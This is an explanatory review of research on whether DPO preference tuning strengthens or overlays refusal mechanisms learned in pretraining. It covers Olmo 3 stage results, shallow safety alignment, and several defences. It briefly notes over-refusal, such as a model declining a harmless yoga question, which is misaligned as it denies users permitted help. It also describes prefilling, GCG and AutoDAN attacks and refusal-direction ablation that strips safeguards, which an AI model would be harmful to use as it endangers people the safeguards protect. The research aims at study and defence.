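# Whether preference tuning strengthens or overlays the safety a language model learned in pretraining

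## The question and the training stages behind it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers first train the network on trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. They then train it further on much smaller, purpose-made collections until it behaves as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses requests whose answers could help someone do harm. When researchers measure a model's safety, they mostly measure whether it refuses such requests.

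A language model may develop some mechanism for refusing during pretraining, although reliable refusals appear only in the later stages. The web text it learns to predict contains many examples of people declining to help, and newer copies of the web probably contain the output of earlier chatbots too. Later training could strengthen that mechanism, or it could add a separate habit on top and leave everything beneath unchanged. Most experiments that bear on this question used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by commercial standards. Many of them also studied training by imitation, although the dispute is about training on preferences.

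### One harmful request, followed through training

Suppose a user asks a language model for an email that impersonates a neighbour's bank to get the neighbour to reveal a password. The handling of this request is easiest to trace through the training stages of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage.

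The first stage is pretraining, which trains a model to raise the probability of whichever token (a word or a fragment of one) actually came next in a text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run over up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the phishing request, it may write the email, but it may also write three more requests like it, as if from a list, or a forum reply scolding the person who asked. The objective favours likely text, whether or not that text is harmful. The line between pretraining and later training is blurred, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into "midtraining", a further 100 billion tokens of selected material that still counts as part of the base model's training.

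Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. The phishing request would be paired with a written refusal, and training would raise the probability of each token in that refusal. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, contain about 2.15 million prompts, roughly 110,000 of them from three safety collections.

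Preference tuning comes next. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, such as a refusal and a finished phishing email, with a judgement of which is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) puts it, tunes the model "directly on pairwise (chosen, rejected) data". It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from when DPO began. That copy is normally the SFT checkpoint, which already refuses many requests, so DPO seldom has to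 teach refusal from scratch.

The preferred answer in a training pair need not be the safer one. About 27,000 of the 260,000 DPO prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct come from safety collections, but in many of the pairs the chosen answer is simply the one a large model wrote, and the rejected answer is the one a very small model wrote. *OLMo-Detect* describes a pipeline in which GPT-4o graded answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not for harmlessness, so a well-written phishing email could in principle be the preferred answer.

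Olmo 3's training ends with a round of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage on 436 harmful requests from a test set called SORRY-Bench, using another language model to mark the answers as safe or unsafe. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, compared with 3.0% after SFT, 5.3% after DPO and 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second set of 1,200 prompts, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8%, 8.9% and 9.8%, in the same order.

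Nearly all of the improvement came before preference tuning started, and DPO then reversed a little of it, though how much is uncertain. On SORRY-Bench the rise is about ten answers, and the developers' own safety score for the same model, where higher is safer, barely changed between SFT (89.5) and DPO (89.9). For the 32-billion-parameter model, however, their score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. A finding about "post-training" may therefore be a finding about SFT, so it helps to check which of the two a study used.

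### What counts as a refusal, and as a successful attack

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to give the requested help. Researchers often count refusals by looking for stock phrases. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten patterns such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals that use unusual wording and wrongly counts answers that apologise and then comply, but in their checks it agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of answers.

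The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, under a stated attack, that the model answers harmfully. The attack may be the plain request, in which case the ASR is what Latif and colleagues call the unsafe rate, or it may be a rewording or disguise meant to get past the refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whoever or whatever decides what counts as success the judge, and argue that many published comparisons of ASRs compare unlike things. The choice of judge made a large difference to the Olmo 3 figures. SORRY-Bench's own judge put the base model at 55.4% and the DPO model at 24.9%, while the judge that Latif and colleagues chose put them at 39.0% and 5.3%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the ASR of the same attack can also drop sharply when a success has to hold up over ten evaluations instead of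 one.

For base models, the ASR is not simply 100% minus the refusal rate, because a base model that answers the phishing request by repeating it has neither refused nor helped. An ASR of 39% therefore does not mean that the base model refused the other 61% of requests, and a fall in ASR after tuning may come partly from answers that were merely incoherent before. A low ASR is also not good in itself. A model that refuses everything scores zero, but it also refuses harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

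### Four hypotheses

*Strengthening* is the hypothesis that preference tuning works by increasing the use of safety mechanisms formed in pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. In two of the three, refusal depended on the same "refusal direction" before and after tuning, a direction in the model's internal activations whose presence makes it refuse. The post concludes that chat tuning was "upweighting" circuitry that already existed. However, because it compared base models with finished chat models, it cannot show which stage of tuning increased refusal.

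*Overlay* is the hypothesis that preference tuning adds a separate, removable change in behaviour and leaves what the model learned in pretraining in place. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue for a version they call the Outer Onion Hypothesis, in which later training can remove risks near the surface of a model's behaviour but hardly affects those absorbed early in pretraining. Their own experiments used SFT. An earlier, more general form of the idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises as the view that alignment mainly changes the style of a model's output and not its core capabilities.

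The two hypotheses are less opposed than they look, because a mechanism learned in pretraining can still be easy to switch off. People who think safety tuning is shallow often cite how easily it can be removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists, among other evidence, that further training on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo refusals and that a single internal direction can mediate them. But a direction of this kind was also found in base models, so fragility alone does not favour overlay.

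There are two other possibilities. *Erosion* is the loss of refusal behaviour during a later training stage. Lu and colleagues measure it as the refusal rate at the SFT checkpoint minus the rate after the next stage, which separates how much refusal a model began with from how much the new training removed. In *simple addition*, base safety and tuned safety contribute independently of each other. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a result that at least resembles this in *Alignment Pretraining*. Differences they had created between base models shrank under identical SFT and DPO but did not vanish. They measured how often a model picks the worse of two actions in a described scenario, not how often it answers harmful requests.

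| Hypothesis | Internal mechanisms before and after tuning | ASR after tuning | ASR after later benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The same mechanism in both, in heavier use afterwards | Falls most where the base model's mechanism was already strong | Rises least where the base model's mechanism was strong |
| Overlay | A new change on top; the pretrained mechanisms stay as they were | Falls to a similar level whatever the base model | Returns towards the base model's level |
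| Erosion | The refusal mechanism is weaker, or in lighter use, after the stage | Rises compared with the stage before | May rise further |
| Simple addition | Two separate contributions, neither altering the other | Falls by the same amount for every base model | The tuned share may go; the base model's share stays |

*Benign fine-tuning, in the last column, is further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics, with no safety content.*

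The third column suggests an experiment in which two base models, one safer than the other, are tuned identically and compared by how far their ASRs fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary base model has an ASR of 50% and the safer one 20%, or odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. If tuning divides the odds by nine in both cases, the ASRs end at 10% and 2.7%. This is simple addition on the log-odds scale. Overlay would put both models near 10%, and strengthening would put the safer model below 2.7%. Percentage points are a misleading measure here because a model that starts with a low ASR has less room to fall. In the simple addition case, the ordinary model improves by 40 points and the safer one by only 17, which a reader could mistake for evidence that tuning does less for safer models.

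### Surviving capability and reused mechanisms

Much of this literature does not separate two questions. The first is whether harmful capability survives tuning, for example whether the model can still write a phishing email if something gets it past the refusal. The second is whether tuning uses safety mechanisms formed in pretraining. Maini and colleagues address the first question when they write that "alignment is *not* unlearning". Their answer is compatible with strengthening, because strengthening a refusal mechanism does not delete the model's knowledge of how to write a phishing email. A successful attack on a tuned model therefore shows that the capability is still there, but it does not show where the refusal came from.

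A network can represent something without acting on it, which complicates the question about mechanisms. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions by fitting simple classifiers, called probes, to the models' internal states. In every model, the probes could detect almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true, but several base models did not use that information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. Refusal could work the same way. A base model might represent the phishing request as harmful but still comply, until tuning connects that representation to refusal. The model would then have learned to recognize harm in pretraining and to refuse because of it in tuning, which neither strengthening nor overlay describes well.

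### Why developers need the answer

The answer determines where a developer training a model from scratch should direct its safety work. If tuning strengthens the safety learned in pretraining, safer pretraining data helps twice, first by making the base model safer and again when tuning amplifies that gain. If tuning is an overlay, the base model's own tendency to refuse adds little to the finished assistant while the overlay holds, and matters mainly if the overlay is removed. If the effects of the two stages simply add together, the developer can work on whichever stage yields more safety for the same effort.

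Training a model to be safe is rarely faster in pretraining than in post-training. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took roughly 56 days to train, about 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Tice and colleagues obtained most of their benefit by adding text only in the final tenth of base-model training, which a developer can do to an existing model.

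A hospital or school that tunes an open model on its own harmless documents wants to know whether the model will still refuse harmful requests afterwards. It usually has only the model's benchmark scores to go on, and these can mislead. Lu and colleagues trained six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave all six the same SFT. The copies then scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability, but the same DPO run reduced refusal much more in some copies than in others.

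## What the DPO loss can change in a pretrained model

Results from the six copies that Lu and colleagues tuned suggest that the starting model affects what DPO does to refusals. One possible reason is that the DPO loss includes the reference model. Ideal training would produce a reweighted version of the reference model, but actual training runs depart from this ideal, and they depart from it substantially for refusals.

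### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from the goal that RLHF already had, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ a complete answer and $r(x,y)$ the reward for that answer. The model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the reference model does so with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. For each request, the goal is to choose $\pi$ so as to maximise

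$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second penalizes the model for drifting from the reference, as measured by the KL divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is, so a large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model close to the reference.

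With the penalty written out, the goal is to maximise the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by its own total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives

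$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum occurs where the divergence is zero, which is when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal tuned model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

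Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets rid of it by solving the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. It then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which people prefer answer $y_w$ (the winner) to answer $y_l$ (the loser) with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and what remains is the margin

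$$m_\theta=\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big),\qquad \Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network in training, and $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ over all the pairs in the preference data, and it falls as the margin rises. For a single pair, its gradient is

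$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which a small parameter change increases a quantity fastest. Training steps go against the gradient of the loss, so they push the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ scales this push. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model and its reference are identical, about 0.27 at a margin of 1, and less than 0.02 at a margin of 4, so a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has hardly any further influence.

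Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film-review sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF and was much simpler to implement and train.

### What the optimum does to a refusal rate

Suppose that every refusal of the phishing request earns a reward $2\beta$ higher than every answer that complies. In the ideal tuned model, the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying no longer contains $Z(x)$, and

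$$\text{odds of refusing after tuning}=\text{odds of refusing before}\times e^{2}\approx 7.4\times\text{odds before}$$

A reference model that refuses 10% of the time has odds of refusal of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives about 0.82 to 1, or a refusal rate of 45%. The same multiplication raises a 40% refusal rate to 83%, but a 1% rate to only 7%. If the reference model never refused, the tuned model wouldn't either.

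In the terms of the four hypotheses, this is simple addition, since every model gains exactly 2 in log-odds. Strengthening would require a larger gain for the safer model, and nothing in the formula provides one. The change can still look like amplification, because the optimum only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, and a model that starts with more refusals than another also ends with more.

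The size of the multiplier also matters, and the example used a very small one. At $\beta=0.1$, the default value of Rafailov and colleagues, a reward gap of $2\beta$ means that people prefer the refusal only 55% of the time. If they preferred it 90% of the time, the gap would be about 2.2, and the odds of refusing would rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. A model that had refused one request in 100,000 would then refuse practically always, as would a model that had refused 40% of them. Their refusal rates would no longer show the difference between the starting models, as the overlay view predicts. If people prefer the refusal in every comparison, as is often the case in safety data, the loss has no minimum, because widening the reward gap always reduces it a little more. The gap then keeps growing until the training run ends, so the number and size of the training steps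 partly determine how much the starting model still affects the refusal rate.

More fundamentally, the formula cannot settle the question because it treats each request separately, as if training could change the answers to one request without affecting any other. A network uses the same parameters for every request, so training on the phishing email also changes its answer to a request for ransomware, by an amount that depends on how similarly it represents the two requests internally. Two reference models might each refuse the phishing request 10% of the time, though one represents many kinds of harmful request in a similar way and the other has merely seen a lot of text about phishing. The formula gives them the same optimum for the phishing request, but a few thousand training pairs could leave them with very different refusal rates on other requests. Rafailov and colleagues left open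 how well DPO generalises to requests unlike its training data.

Pretraining may well affect DPO mainly through the model's representations rather than its initial refusal rate. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li analysed DPO in a simplified setting where only the last layer of the network learns. They found that how fast it learns a preference depends on how distinguishable the relevant embeddings are (an embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a text). A base model whose embeddings already separate harmful from harmless requests should therefore learn refusal faster, even if it seldom refuses before tuning. This would be a form of strengthening that the odds formula cannot show.

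The refusal rate that DPO multiplies is also only partly the work of pretraining, because the reference model has normally been through SFT.

### A wider margin without more refusals

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. It can therefore fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single training prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

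The cause is the similarity of the two answers. The gradient pushes towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and if the network represents both in nearly the same way, the two pushes largely cancel. The remainder points away from what the answers share, which may be their meaning. Two differently worded refusals would be such a pair. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* describes the opposite failure, in which the rejected, unsafe answer becomes more likely even as the margin widens.

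DPO can make the preferred refusals much more likely without changing what the model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make a Portuguese-language model of 1.72 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. The second attempt paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. After 153 steps, the model ordered nearly all the training pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But it refused none of 16 harmful requests that it had not trained on, and its answers to four of the training prompts had not changed.

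Likelihood displacement cannot explain this, because the preferred refusals had become more likely. They contributed +0.85 to the margin, which at $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a rise of 8.5 in log-probability, or a factor of nearly 5,000. But a particular refusal several sentences long starts with a very low probability, and the gain can be spread over all of its tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model opened its answer with "Sorry" once in 10,000 times, and that training raised this tenfold, with the rest of the gain going to the words that follow. The model would still begin to comply 999 times in 1,000. The training margin compares two fixed texts, but the model's behaviour when it writes freely depends on the first token it picks. Menezes and colleagues give much the same explanation.

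Calling the margin "perfect" overstates how finished the training was. A margin has no upper limit, and at 1.03 the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ had fallen only from 0.50 to 0.26, so a longer run or larger steps might have changed the answers. Sixteen prompts are also too few to exclude a modest effect, since a model that refuses 10% of requests would refuse none of 16 nearly one time in five. The result does show that a good margin is not evidence that a model will refuse. It also fits the odds formula better than it first appears, because multiplying a very small refusal rate by a moderate number gives another small rate.

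Menezes and colleagues did succeed with SFT. They trained the second generation of the model, which refused about 1–3% of harmful requests, on 1,539 refusals mixed with harmless examples. It then refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, but also 9.2% of harmless ones. This result is only loosely comparable with the second DPO attempt, which used a different model and different data. However, a third DPO attempt, with about 28,400 ready-made pairs, started from the same checkpoint as the SFT and also failed.

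### Why the change gathers in the first few tokens

The first token also matters in models other than the Brazilian one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, token by token, on harmful answers. The probabilities from the two versions differed strongly for the first few tokens and much less for the rest. Developers usually tune chat models like these with both SFT and preference tuning, so the finding applies to post-training as a whole, not to DPO in particular.

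Qi and colleagues then showed that starting a base model's answers with a refusal can prevent most of the harmful ones. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for the Gemma base model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had learned in pretraining that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Tuning could therefore make a model look safe just by changing how its answers begin.

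In the reverse experiment, Qi and colleagues made the Llama chat model start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. The chat model had a low attack success rate on plain requests because it seldom began a harmful answer, but its ability to finish one was largely intact.

These results give some support to two of the hypotheses, overlay and strengthening. A change confined to a few tokens is easy to get around, which fits overlay. But the change works only because the pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so tuning relies on something formed in pretraining, which fits strengthening. How many token positions a change affects is a separate question from how deep in the network it lies.

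Qi and colleagues attributed the pattern to a gap in the training data. People who write example answers for SFT do not start with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. DPO data usually have the same gap, since the preferred answer is a refusal from its first word.

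*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on the gradient. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient in both SFT and DPO is a sum of contributions from each token. The network gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Raising the correct token's score slightly raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, that factor is 0.98. If it gives "that" a probability of 0.97 after "Sorry, I can't help with", the factor is 0.03, so that token adds very little to the gradient. Lyu and colleagues call the tendency to carry on as the text began "autoregressive consistency". They prove that if the base model gives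 every token after some point a probability close to 1, then SFT and DPO with small enough steps change the probabilities after that point very little.

DPO also pushes only weakly against the later tokens of a rejected harmful answer, because the base model is fairly sure of each next token once the answer is under way. DPO's weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ does not correct this, since it scales all the tokens of a pair equally.

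The proof assumes more certainty than real models have. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities of only around 0.5 for the later tokens of refusals and harmful answers, though this was well above the probabilities of the first few. At 0.5, the loss can still push on a token with half its maximum strength. Consistency can therefore explain why the early tokens change most, but not why the later ones would hardly change. The gap in the training data probably accounts for much of the rest. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different proof, in which the gradient concentrates on the positions that determine whether the response is harmful and vanishes after them.

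### DPO and SFT when an answer has already begun badly

If DPO mostly changes how an answer starts, it should work poorly when the answer has already started harmfully. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, tested this on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They tuned each model in several ways, then had it continue from the beginning of a harmful answer, which is called a prefilling attack. The original Llama model continued harmfully in 54.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% after DPO and 7.1% after SFT. For Gemma, the figures were 34.6%, 6.0% and 1.0%.

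Part of this gap may come from the data. The SFT model had trained on examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, as in the test, and the published table does not show whether the DPO model had too. In a separate comparison, adding such examples also made DPO considerably more robust. The gap does not extend to other attacks. Against GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, the Llama model had an ASR of 13.3% after DPO and 14.3% after SFT. Against AutoDAN, which searches for natural-sounding disguises, its ASR was 13.8% after DPO and 13.6% after SFT. Against harmful requests built up over several turns, neither method helped the Llama model much, and DPO did better than SFT on the Gemma model (44.6% against 50.5%).

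Zhao and colleagues use DPO's gradient to explain why training can leave refusals unlikely. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ shrinks as the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer grows, so DPO stops raising the refusal's probability once the margin is large enough, even if that probability is still low. DPO can also widen the margin mainly by making the harmful answer less likely. Consistent with this, they found that after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did. SFT keeps raising the refusal's probability toward 1 because its loss doesn't compare the refusal with another answer.

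### Remedies and their measured effect

Most of the proposed remedies put refusals where ordinary training data have none. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with SFT on a mix of these and harmless instructions. The model gives a refusal very low probability at that point, so the gradient there is large, and the method should work under both explanations of the early-token pattern.

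Zhao and colleagues combined examples of this kind with a penalty that lowers the probability of harmful answers relative to the reference model. The refusal term in this loss, which they call DOOR, does not fade as the margin grows. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". They identify these as the tokens that a DPO-tuned model makes much more likely than the reference model does.

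Lyu and colleagues found that a model trained on the recovery examples learns to recover from a bad start but remains vulnerable when a harmful passage appears partway through an answer that began as a refusal. They therefore inserted harmful passages at random positions, picked the position where the model was most likely to continue harmfully, and used SFT to train it to return to the refusal from there.

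| Remedy | Training method | Test | ASR without the remedy | ASR with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi and colleagues) | SFT | Answer begins with 5–40 harmful tokens | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Limit on changes to the first five tokens (Qi and colleagues) | SFT with a constraint | Plain requests, after further training on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| DOOR (Zhao and colleagues) | SFT on refusals plus a penalty on harmful answers | Answer begins harmfully | 21.0% (DPO) | 5.5% |
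| W-DOOR (Zhao and colleagues) | The same, with weighted tokens | Answer begins harmfully | 21.0% (DPO) | 3.4% |
| Harmful passages at the worst of several random positions (Lyu and colleagues) | SFT | Harmful passage partway through a refusal | 18–34% (recovery examples) | 3–6% |

*The first, second and last rows are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the other two for Llama-3-8B. The requests and judges differ between studies, so only figures within a row are comparable.*

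Each remedy works best against the attack it resembles. The recovery examples only halved the ASR of GCG on one set of requests, from 36.5% to 18.4%, although they did better on another. W-DOOR lowered the ASR of multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B only from 52.1% to 44.7%. The side effects were mostly small. With the recovery examples, a judge preferred the model's answers to a fixed competitor's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. W-DOOR raised the refusal rate on an over-refusal test from 40.9% to 44.0%.

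Every row of the table relies on SFT, alone or as part of a combined loss. The remedy closest to DPO is to use better data. Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's embeddings of the two answers in each preference pair were, then removed the pairs with the highest similarity before training. This prevented the collapse in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

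Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, changed the preference loss for models that reason in writing before they answer. In about 15% of the failures they inspected, the reasoning and the answer did not match, for instance because sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer. Their loss scores the two parts separately and puts more weight on whichever is more harmful. They report better resistance to disguised requests than with ordinary DPO. But a large part of the improvement came from an earlier stage, SFT on written reasoning about why a request is harmful. For Llama-2-7B, this SFT brought the average ASR over several kinds of disguise to 7.6%, compared with 26.0% for SFT on plain safety examples.

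Two methods from autumn 2026 also have the model reason about or assess the request first, and both changed where tuning alters the model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes ordinary safety tuning as a change "almost exclusively over the first few output tokens". It trains the model to write a short assessment and a decision before answering, and the difference from the untuned model then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models with verifiable rewards. It reports that the difference from the base model stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts but remains low on general ones. The early-token pattern therefore results from the usual losses and data, and developers can change it by changing them.

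## Refusal mechanisms already present in base models

Preference tuning can strengthen a refusal mechanism only if the base model already has one. Several studies have found something like one in base models, but their findings differ on how much of it tuning reuses and where base models learned it. Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they cannot separate the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT.

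### How to compute a refusal direction

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer of the network adds to these numbers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. It can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular pattern of change across the numbers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the pattern that separates requests a chat model refuses from requests it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens after the instruction, just before the answer starts. Then they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

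$$\mathbf r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmful}}}\mathbf x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in D_{\text{harmless}}}\mathbf x(t)$$

Here $\mathbf x(t)$ is the activation for prompt $t$, and each $D$ is a set of prompts. Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate for $\mathbf r$. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least.

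They used the direction in two ways. Adding $\mathbf r$ to the activations of a harmless prompt moves them towards the harmful average. Ablation does the opposite job, by deleting whatever part of an activation lies along the direction:

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf r}\,(\hat{\mathbf r}^{\top}\mathbf x)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is $\mathbf r$ scaled to length 1. If activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (5, 2) and a harmless average of (1, 2), then $\mathbf r$ would be (4, 0), and ablation would turn an activation of (6, 3) into (0, 3).

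In 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction from the model's activations sharply reduced refusals, and adding it caused them. Removing it cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The models included Llama and Gemma, whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety, and Qwen and Yi, whose developers had used only fine-tuning. Having such a direction therefore doesn't show that a model was preference-tuned.

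Arditi and colleagues then took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when an activation points along the direction and 0 when the two are at right angles. In the base models, similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that safety tuning repurposes an existing representation.

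However, this does not show what the direction does in a base model. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes recognition of harm with refusal. Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models don't refuse, and they acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". A base model that recognised harmful topics would pass their test even if it never refused anything.

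### Refusals before any safety tuning

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, at least when the prompt presents the request as one made to an assistant. In tests reported in a LessWrong post, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of 100 harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90%, as measured by counting stock refusal phrases. According to the post, small changes to the prompt can shift a base model's refusal rate considerably.

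They also intervened on the base models' activations, which Arditi and colleagues had not done. Adding a refusal direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and many harmless ones too. It made little difference whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. Ablating the direction removed nearly all of the two base models' default refusals. This is stronger evidence than the similarity test because it shows that these base models use the direction when they refuse.

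LLaMA 1 7B was the exception. It refused about half of the requests, but bluntly, often claiming that it did not understand or could not help, which the post calls an "incompetent refusal". Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a direction still produced refusals in the base model, but ablating it did not stop them. Ablating the direction from Vicuna's own activations stopped Vicuna's refusals, but ablating the one from LLaMA did not, so Vicuna's refusals depended on something that the base model's direction did not capture.

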